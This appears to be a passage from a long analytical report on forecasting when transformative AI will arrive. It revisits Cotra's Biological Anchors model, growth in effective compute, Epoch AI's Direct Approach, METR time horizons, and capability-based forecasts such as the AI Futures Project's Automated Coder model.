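The arrival formula converts these rates into dates. Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI was roughly 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the largest training runs of 2020.

| Rates used | Effective compute per year | Time to grow by 12 OOMs | Date, counting from 2020 |
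|---|---|---|---|
| All as assumed | 3.6x | 21.6 years | 2041 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7x | 17.9 years | 2037 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11.7 years | 2031 |

Correcting the growth error therefore moves the forecast about ten years earlier. Cotra would have had to lower the compute requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude to get the same shift. But counting chips and training time more accurately would have recovered fewer than four of those years, because most of the error was in the part of effective compute that is hardest to measure.

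The assumed rate of 3.6x a year is debatable. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5x a year. Crox gave the same figure for Davidson's original model and put the measured rate at about 12x. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at 2.5x and 11 years at 12x, so the error is nearly twice as large as it is with the 3.6x rate.

Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress, and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was the image-recognition study that found the 44-fold improvement. In that study, the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once, and because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly as they could for an image benchmark.

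Cotra's adjustment explains less than half of the algorithmic error. Even with the unadjusted halving time of 16 months, or 1.7x progress a year, the forecast would have taken 18 years to cover the twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, which was matching a 2012 image model. That was an easy task, and later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones.

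### Why the sum gives 2041 and the report gave 2052

Cotra projected that spending would grow more slowly after about 2040, and eventually only as fast as the economy, which she expected to grow 3% a year.

With Alexander's rounded figures, effective compute grows by 9.4 of the twelve OOMs needed by 2040. If spending then grows at 3% a year, effective compute grows by only about 0.23 OOM a year, and the remaining 2.6 OOMs take another eleven years, until 2051.

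That is surprisingly close to her median of 2052 for such a rough calculation. In her model, spending growth slows gradually, hardware prices level off, and algorithms have limited room to improve, with less room under the anchors that already imply a low compute requirement. Still, the slowdown after 2040 accounts for most of the difference from 2041.

### Did the requirement matter?

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. This account leaves out that Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate a small share of AI research.

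The faster growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028. Crox's final scenarios, most of which assume that growth slows, averaged 2030. Growth data accounted for much of the change, but a new judgement about the requirement accounted for at least as much.

Alexander has another reason to think the requirement hardly mattered. He says Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the model's estimates. This looks right for the median. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about half an order of magnitude below the median of the whole distribution, which is a difference of only a year or two at Cotra's growth rates.

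A forecast's median can stay the same while its probabilities for earlier and later dates change a lot. If the forecaster in the running example narrows her range from twelve OOMs to two, 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, the median arrival is still six years away, but the chance of arrival within three years falls from 25% to zero and the chance within nine years rises from 75% to 100%. Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses have a combined weight of 25% and supply much of her probability for early dates, so dropping them would have removed most of the probability she gave to transformative AI by 2031.

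Alexander also says that the difference between the horizons matters little when the total distance is twelve OOMs. But the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven OOMs apart, a gap that takes 12.6 years to cover at 3.6x growth a year and 6.8 years at 10.7x. At the assumed rate, the gap accounts for more years than the entire growth error.

An earlier experiment also makes the model look less sensitive to its assumptions than it is. *Biological Anchors* reweighted the anchors, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but faster algorithms made the date earlier while the changes to spending and prices made it later, so the effects partly offset each other. In the same run, four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070, and the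 other two implied that transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive this century.

### What the critics noticed at the time

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model came down to the assumption that Moore's Law (here, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation) would continue indefinitely. If the trend continues for long enough, developers will have enough compute for almost any method, including a simulated rerun of evolution.

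The forecast does depend on falling compute prices. If prices had stayed at their 2020 level, the calculation that gave 2051 would give about 2084. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. This understates the objection, because a slowdown in chip progress is far more likely than a meteor strike, and Cotra herself expected prices to level off. But hardware prices have roughly followed her forecast so far, and the earlier transformative AI arrives, the less it depends on decades of further price falls.

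Nostalgebraist made a better point almost in passing, complaining that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model and singling out its forecast of algorithmic progress as thinly researched.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model understated uncertainty by using fixed values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had made a similar criticism.

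A rough calculation suggests that Hobbhahn's change would have left a forecaster less surprised by the pace of progress, but still surprised. Suppose the compute requirement follows a bell curve centred on 10^35 FLOP with a standard deviation of 5.3 OOMs, the figure from the earlier illustration of Cotra's anchors. If compute grows 3.6x a year, the chance that developers have enough by 2031 is 13%. A forecaster who had given even a 25% probability to growth of 10.7x would have put that chance at 21%, and her median would have moved only about three years earlier, to 2038.

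Yudkowsky expected Cotra's dates to be too late, though he didn't forecast any growth rate. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, either deep learning would produce transformative AI soon, or researchers would invent a better method well before the 2050s. Progress so far fits the first possibility, and Alexander credits Yudkowsky with predicting the direction of Cotra's error.

### Other forecasters' growth rates in the same model

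*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to an experiment on the growth inputs. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the superforecasters, 31 or 32 answered each of the three questions relevant to Cotra's inputs. The analysts put the median answers into her model without changing her distribution of compute requirements.

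| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With Cotra's compute requirement unchanged, the superforecasters' growth inputs lowered the chance of having enough compute by 2050 from about 46% to 20% and moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Even their most aggressive inputs gave a median of 2065. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

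The tournament's questions differed slightly from Cotra's. They used retail chip prices, for instance, though large companies pay two to three times less, and the question about algorithms covered only image recognition. But some of the forecasts were also out of date. Several participants used old price data and unknowingly predicted that the cheapest compute in future would cost more than it already did. Many estimated spending by applying a modest multiplier to current costs. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run so far had already passed the superforecasters' median for 2024.

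Compute tracking can correct these errors, and within a year it had corrected some of them. The superforecasters were less pessimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, but a halving time of 1.6 years is still only a 1.5x improvement a year, half the rate Crox used.

Better growth data probably wouldn't have changed the superforecasters' overall view much, because most of their disagreement with Cotra was about something other than the three inputs. With their inputs, her model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

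### A date that nothing has tested yet

Correcting the growth rate makes the forecast earlier and almost twice as precise in years, even though uncertainty about the requirement stays the same. The requirement's standard deviation of 5.3 OOMs equals 9.5 years of growth at 3.6x a year, but 5.1 years at 10.7x. This counts heavily against the claim that compute data can't improve a forecast while the requirement is so uncertain, provided that the data include algorithmic progress and growth continues at the measured rate.

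The corrected forecast also agrees with what many people now expect, but this doesn't show that Cotra had the requirement about right, because different combinations of requirement and growth rate can give the same date. Alexander says it's still hard to tell whether the model worked as intended or was lucky. Growth of 10.7x a year from 2020 reaches 10^33.3 FLOP in 2030, and growth of 3.6x a year reaches 10^28.6, so either requirement is consistent with 2030. Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's model by changing only the requirement distribution.

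Today's expectations aren't an independent check either, because many forecasters formed them from the same growth data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the speed of the human brain to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Their dates fit today's expectations at least as well as Cotra's corrected date does, even though their method ignored the compute needed for training.

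The years since 2020 are only a weak test of the estimated compute requirement. Six years of growth at 10.7x a year bring effective compute to about 10^29.2 FLOP, and the same bell curve puts only about 14% of the probability below that level. We would therefore expect no transformative AI so far under Cotra's distribution, but we would also expect none if the true requirement were 10^31 or 10^40 FLOP.

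## How observed capabilities change the estimate of required compute

A natural reply to the argument about orders of magnitude is that if the compute requirement is the uncertain term, forecasters should look for evidence about it. Which tasks today's AI can and can't do may be such evidence. The fact that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy is also evidence, but weaker evidence.

### Learning from the absence of transformative AI

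Suppose effective compute has reached some level c and transformative AI hasn't arrived. A forecaster can then remove every requirement up to c and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Statisticians call this truncation:

P(requirement ≤ x, given that it exceeds c) = [P(requirement ≤ x) − P(requirement ≤ c)] / [1 − P(requirement ≤ c)]

Scaling up the higher requirements in proportion is right here, unlike in the dispute over Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude, because the absence is equally likely under all of them. The hazard rate follows from the same step:

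hazard rate = annual growth in OOMs × density at c / remaining probability

The density is the probability per OOM, and the formula is accurate when the density changes little within a year. In the running example, the density is 1/12 everywhere, so the hazard rate rises from 1/12 to 1/9 after 3 OOMs without arrival.

Waiting also raises the median requirement from 10^31 to 10^32.5 FLOP, because the forecaster has ruled out her lowest values. Effective compute has risen by 3 OOMs in the same period, so the median distance falls from 6 OOMs to 4.5. But because three years have passed, the median date is now seven and a half years after the original forecast instead of six.

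The hazard rate rises more steeply for a bell curve. With Barnett's estimate, which is centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the rate is under 1% per OOM at 10^25 FLOP, 6% at 10^28 and 27% at 10^32. If the forecaster in the running example gives a 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough, her rate rises only from 5.8% to 7.1% over the first 3 OOMs. Over the same 3 OOMs, her probability that compute alone is never enough rises from 30% to 36%, because she would also expect a long wait if that were true.

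This assumes that transformative AI would have appeared as soon as there was enough compute. Suppose instead that building and deploying it takes two years. If it hasn't arrived after three years, the forecaster can rule out only the requirements that compute had passed by the end of the first year. Eleven OOMs remain instead of nine, and there is a 2/11 (18%) chance that developers already have enough compute but haven't finished building and deploying transformative AI.

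Barnett and Besiroglu had a related problem. When they cut off their distribution at 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in early 2023, the probability density jumped from zero to its full value at that point. They thought most people would also want to lower the probability of requirements slightly above the cutoff. So they assumed that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs.

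In Epoch AI's version, the rate doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The model includes eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. If we define the required compute as the amount at which the average wait for transformative AI is one year, these assumptions give the following chances of having seen none.

| Requirement | Chance of no arrival so far |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Almost zero |
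| 10^25 FLOP | 22% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 83% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 98% |

A requirement of 10^28 FLOP becomes about a sixth less likely relative to very high requirements, even though no training run had used even a thousandth of that compute. How far the effect extends depends on the doubling, which Epoch AI chose in order to smooth the curve and didn't estimate from data.

### Adding evidence about capabilities

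A forecaster who observes a capability can use Bayes' rule to update her estimate of the required compute. She multiplies the probability of each possible requirement by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result if that requirement were correct. She then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

We can divide the original range of the running example into three bands of four OOMs each. After three years without transformative AI, only one OOM of the lowest band remains, so the bands hold 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 of the probability. Now suppose an AI system does something impressive. The likelihoods here are invented.

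| Requirement | Probability before | Likelihood of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP | 11% | 0.8 | 0.089 | 29% |
| 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP | 44% | 0.4 | 0.178 | 57% |
| 10^33 to 10^37 FLOP | 44% | 0.1 | 0.044 | 14% |

The median distance falls from 4.5 OOMs to 2.5, which brings the median arrival two years closer. Learning that current compute was twice the estimate moved the median arrival by less than two months. But the central 90% interval shrinks only from 8.1 OOMs to 7.4. It excludes just the top 5% of the probability, and the highest band still holds 14%, so the interval still extends into that band. A single result can therefore change the expected date a great deal while leaving most of the uncertainty that critics cite.

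Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. A result with likelihoods of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 would have the same effect, however surprising it was. If the likelihoods are equal, the result doesn't change the estimate.

A forecaster can also easily count one piece of evidence twice. If she treats two tests of the same coding skill as independent and applies the likelihoods for each, her median distance falls to 1.1 OOMs. If the second test added no new information, the median should have stayed at 2.5 OOMs.

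The reply needs a reason to think that today's capabilities would be less likely if transformative AI required far more compute than today's systems use. An impressive chess program was once a sign of progress too, even though transformative AI was still very far off.

### The Direct Approach

One candidate method, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a language model would need before a skilled judge could no longer tell its work from a human expert's. The reasoning is that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's must be at least as competent.

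The method starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers have fitted this formula to many training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the excess loss, equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge could use to distinguish human text from the model's.

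Suppose the excess loss is 0.01, in the formula's natural-log units. An ideal judge who starts undecided then needs about 180 tokens on average to become 90% confident (odds of nine to one). People notice much less of the evidence. Epoch AI's median guess is that they need 53 times as much text, or about 9,300 tokens here. That is longer than an average scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,600 tokens.

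According to the fitted formula, a model would need between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP of training to reach that excess loss. Epoch AI's staff thought a transformative model should pass for human over a longer text, about 21,000 tokens at the median, which raises the estimate to roughly 10^35 FLOP.

The same calculation can estimate how far today's models are from that target. It implies that Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would keep a human judge undecided for around 400 tokens. The target is about fifty times longer, and each tenfold increase in length requires 6.5 OOMs more compute, so reaching it would take about eleven OOMs more compute than Chinchilla used.

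Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because competence doesn't require imitating humans. A Go program, for example, can play brilliantly in a style that no human would use. Developers can also reward a model for solving problems instead of training it to copy every habit of the people who solve them.

The bound depends on several assumptions that might fail. The formula has to hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested. It comes from models trained on internet text, while the target is scientific work. The derivation also treats language as a process whose statistics stay the same throughout a text, which Barnett and Besiroglu accept is only an approximation. A model might also pass for a scientist without being one, since a judge who can't repeat an experiment may not notice invented results. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time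 and tools, but this makes the human slowdown even harder to guess.

Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for that slowdown are about 10 and 290. At 6.5 OOMs of compute for each factor of ten, they differ by 9.5 OOMs, almost as much as the spread from the length of the text.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to reduce the uncertainty about the slowdown. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing them with the ideal judge would give the slowdown. If the experiment narrowed the slowdown to a range spanning a factor of three, it would add only about 3 OOMs of uncertainty to the compute estimate. They also suggest testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that developers needed is known. Biological anchors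 can't be tested this way because they estimate the compute only for transformative AI itself.

If the loss of today's models keeps falling as the formula predicts, this supports the formula but doesn't help the forecaster choose the point on the curve at which AI becomes transformative. The same loss is about equally likely whether that point lies at 2,000 tokens or at 200,000, so a Bayesian update on it leaves most of the uncertainty in the estimate of required compute.

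With the bound scaled down to a central estimate, Epoch AI's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a median date of 2029 and a 91% chance by 2100. These figures assume that the trends continue and that transformative AI arrives as soon as there is enough compute. Epoch AI didn't offer them as its overall view.

### Time horizons

The length of the tasks AI can complete looks like more promising evidence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives AI agents a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length means the human's working time, and the AI may be much faster.

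Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the series in round figures.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The task horizon grew 180-fold in about three years, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The Direct Approach estimates that a model would need nearly 15 orders of magnitude more compute to produce text 180 times longer that is still indistinguishable from human writing. Text length and task length are different, but the contrast suggests that practical ability can improve much faster than a forecaster would guess from the loss alone.

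The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to set the compute requirement in its original model. The model's target was an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses a time horizon long enough for an Automated Coder and works out how much more effective compute it would take to reach it.

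*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's figures from January 2026, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If effective compute grows by about one OOM a year, as in Crox's data, these rates are also the growth per OOM. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and assumes that horizons rise steadily with compute.

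| Horizon that would be enough | Distance if each OOM gives 10x | Distance if each OOM gives 3x |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.1 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2.2 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 3.2 OOMs | 6.8 OOMs |

This is a reason to assign unequal likelihoods. If it is sound, a requirement nine OOMs away becomes hard to believe, and even a forecaster who has no idea whether a time horizon of a month or a decade is enough ends up with a narrower range than the one in the running example. It is weakest in assuming that some horizon on METR's kind of task would be enough for transformative AI.

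The measurements have also become much less precise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but there are still only 31 of these. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. This imprecision is tolerable for estimating the compute requirement, because the interval for Opus 4.6 covers only 1.1 OOMs at the faster rate in the table. It is a bigger problem for judging whether the growth has slowed.

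Past a certain length, longer horizons might also matter little. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in early 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Most large software projects consist of shorter tasks that people divide among themselves. If AI agents could divide up projects perfectly, an agent with a horizon of about 80 hours could make progress on projects of any size, and the lower rows of the table would be irrelevant. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

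### Do METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that observed capabilities change the estimate of required compute. Existing systems can do most tasks that take people seconds, so an AI with a horizon of seconds evidently isn't transformative. He also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces, and he cites the AI Futures team's guess that serious self-improvement would require a horizon of weeks to months.

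Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training, not the length of a task. Ordinary training on text gives feedback on every token, so its horizon is about one subjective second. Models that got most of their training this way now complete tasks that take people hours, which, if anything, favours the short-horizon hypothesis. The support is limited because developers have since added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, where feedback may come only at the end.

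To illustrate the size of the effect, we can apply the invented likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 to Cotra's short-, medium- and long-horizon neural-network hypotheses. She gives them weights of 20%, 30% and 15%, which are 31%, 46% and 23% of their combined weight. The update changes these shares to 54%, 41% and 5%. The most likely of the three is then the short-horizon hypothesis, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, instead of the medium-horizon one, with a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

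Truncation doesn't yet rule out the short-horizon hypothesis either. Its median is 10^31 FLOP, and at Crox's growth rate effective compute is now around 10^29.2 FLOP.

### Cotra's revisions

In 2022, two years after finishing most of her report, Cotra raised her own probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She calculated that to justify the higher probability, what she had learned would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

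Her most important reason, however, was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, rather than evidence about AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because faster research would soon produce the remaining capabilities. For example, if researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

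The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. By 2022 she hadn't seen much evidence that AI could, with little compute, learn new skills as efficiently as a person. But she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to, since they could work on coding tasks similar to those in their training.

She therefore gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one second instead of her short-horizon average of 32 seconds. The shorter horizon divides the compute requirement by 32, from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is close to present effective compute. If developers go well past this level without producing transformative AI, truncation will remove much of the weight she added.

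Observed progress came further down her list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling would work, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Results on some benchmarks had far exceeded forecasters' expectations, and she was unsure how much that should count. Her method started from the brain and gave no clear predictions about what a model of a given size could do before transformative AI, so she could not calculate how much those results should change her estimate.

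Finally, she corrected the compute data, because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in her original projections, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, this correction brings every date forward by more than two years. The critics' premise that forecasters know current compute to within a small factor was evidently false for affordable compute in the best-known forecast.

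Another finding shows how much the likelihoods depend on the forecaster's model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research found that developers should train models of a given size on much more data than they had been using. Cotra sets model size by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs, so for her the finding raised the compute requirement. A forecaster who starts from a target loss should lower the requirement, because developers can use the finding to reach that loss with less compute.

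Cotra's new dates gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers also found it odd that, if it hasn't arrived by 2036, these figures imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year until 2040 but only 2% a year over the next decade. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing fast from a low base and couldn't keep growing that fast, which would slow the growth term in the hazard formula. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that spreading it over many years would remove the sudden drop.

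Her recent statements are mostly about more specific milestones. In January 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance that by the end of the year a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She also expected METR's longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by then. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 made 24 hours look far too low, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours but kept the 10%. Other forecasters had told her the 10% was too high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. She thought full automation would also take research judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than people.

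In an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2026, she said that AI better than the top human experts at every remote task would probably arrive in the early 2030s. That is earlier than the date she gave in 2022, even though the bar is higher.

Definitions matter more as the dates get closer. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. She distinguishes "adequacy", when AI research could continue at all without people, from "supremacy", when removing the people would speed it up. She expects adequacy within a couple of years and supremacy about three years after that. In the running example, three years correspond to three OOMs of required compute, which is more than the impressive result changed the estimate.

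### Could the last abilities cost the most?

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can check, which are also the tasks at which AI improves fastest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) expects time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. For METR's less precisely specified tasks, Cotra guessed only that the horizon would be over 100 hours. A forecaster who compared a horizon of years or decades with the table above would conclude that the requirement was very close, but a horizon of 100 hours would fall short of one working month.

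There is also evidence that high benchmark scores don't always carry over to real work. In a randomised trial by METR, access to early-2025 AI tools made software developers slower. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect this to last, and today's systems are far more capable. The trial is still a reason not to infer economic effects from benchmark scores without checking.

A small change to the running example shows how a missing ability limits the update. Suppose transformative AI needs both software skill and research judgement, and each has its own compute requirement, equally likely to fall anywhere in the remaining nine OOMs and independent of the other. The overall requirement is the higher of the two, and its median is 6.4 OOMs away. If developers then master software completely, only judgement is left, so the median distance falls to 4.5 OOMs, and further programming achievements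 can't reduce it.

In practice the two are probably related, because larger models tend to be better at both. Redwood Research's post treats the coding results as evidence about AI research in general, though much weaker evidence than they are about coding. Its author almost doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. This implies that the new evidence was a little over twice as likely if that milestone is reached by then as if it is not. That ratio is substantial, but well below the eight-to-one ratio between the lowest and highest bands in the invented example.

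### Why forecasters still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, when METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was already public. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' overall median must be later than 2050, because it also includes the chance that artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive by 2100.

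The panel's definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But Cotra's milestone for the early 2030s is at least as demanding for remote work, so definitions can't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a date between them in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. His median for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule it out within nine months.

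These people may be drawing different conclusions from the same capabilities, but in the running example that moves the median by only two years. A forecaster who accepts the invented likelihoods has a median 2.5 years away, and one who thinks the impressive result is uninformative has a median 4.5 years away. Even someone certain that the requirement is at the top of the range would expect transformative AI within nine years. A forecaster with a median of 2050 must therefore expect slower growth in effective compute, a much higher requirement or obstacles other than compute. For slower growth alone to delay the median until 2050, effective compute would have to grow by only 0.19 OOM a year, since the median requirement is 4.5 OOMs away. That is barely more than falling chip prices would provide with flat budgets and no better algorithms.

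## Whether capability trends make compute data redundant

If observed capabilities narrow the forecast more than FLOP counts do, a forecaster might stop counting FLOP. She could plot a measure of capability over time, extend the trend, and read off the year it reaches the level she considers transformative. This challenges compute tracking more directly than the argument about orders of magnitude does, because a forecaster who takes this approach accepts that people can forecast the date and denies only that compute data help.

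One measurement makes another redundant if, once you know the first, learning the second no longer changes the forecast:

P(arrival by year Y, given the trend and compute) = P(arrival by year Y, given the trend)

Forecasters can extrapolate capability trends to estimate when AI will reach a given level without looking at compute data. The data is redundant when there is clearly enough compute to sustain the trend until then. Over longer periods compute may run short, and forecasters need the data to judge whether the trend can continue.

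### Forecasts that start from capabilities

Some forecasters extrapolate capabilities directly. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. He didn't feel confident extrapolating that far, partly because growth in compute would probably start to slow towards the end of the period. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trends much past one working month, because automated research might speed progress up and limits on compute might slow it around 2030. Both therefore rely partly on expectations about compute to judge how far to extrapolate.

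The AI Futures Project has gone furthest in replacing biological anchors with measured capabilities. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers. At first it relied on time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two methods, based on coding uplift and revenue.

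Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028 without using compute as an input.

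The inputs are uncertain, however. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. The calculation gives May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and 15 points is about one year's progress at the current rate. The forecaster guesses what the developer's revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrives and extends the curve to that point. But revenue also grows when a company raises its margins or moves chips from research to serving paying customers, and the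 curve doesn't separate these causes from better AI.

In the full model, each method sets the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level, using trends in physical compute, human researchers and AI's contribution to research. According to the AI Futures Project, an advantage of relating revenue to capability instead of time is that a slowdown in data-centre construction can then push the forecast date later. The model still has the structure of the arrival formula, but it derives the requirement from observed capabilities instead of from brains and evolution.

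The close agreement between the three methods' dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo, is weaker evidence than it looks. He guessed the parameters for all three, and the team concedes that its existing views may have biased its guesses. The methods also share a projection of effective compute, so an error there would move all three dates together. After further adjustments, the team members' medians for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland).

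### Why the trend doesn't already contain the compute data

Compute grew at a fairly steady rate between 2019 and 2025, so a straight line would fit time horizons about as well against the logarithm of compute as against the date. The compute data were therefore close to redundant for those years, but the two lines give different forecasts once compute growth speeds up or slows down.

Suppose that time horizons depend only on effective compute, and that they double every four months while effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months. If effective compute grows by only 0.5 OOM a year, each doubling takes eight months and the same progress takes about 27 months.

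The table extends the example to longer horizons and adds a slowdown that begins in two years.

| Time horizon, starting from 16 hours | Growth stays at 1 OOM a year | Growth halves now | Growth halves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 32 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 82 months | 58 months |

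A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do month-long tasks can ignore a slowdown two years away. But one who thinks transformative AI needs a time horizon of ten working years would be wrong by almost a year and a half if she extended the trend from before the slowdown.

She might also take a long time to notice her mistake from time horizons alone. A year after growth halves, the horizon would be 2.8 times shorter than the old trend predicted. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, so she could easily miss a shortfall of that size in a single new measurement. Data centre plans would have given her some warning before the slowdown began.

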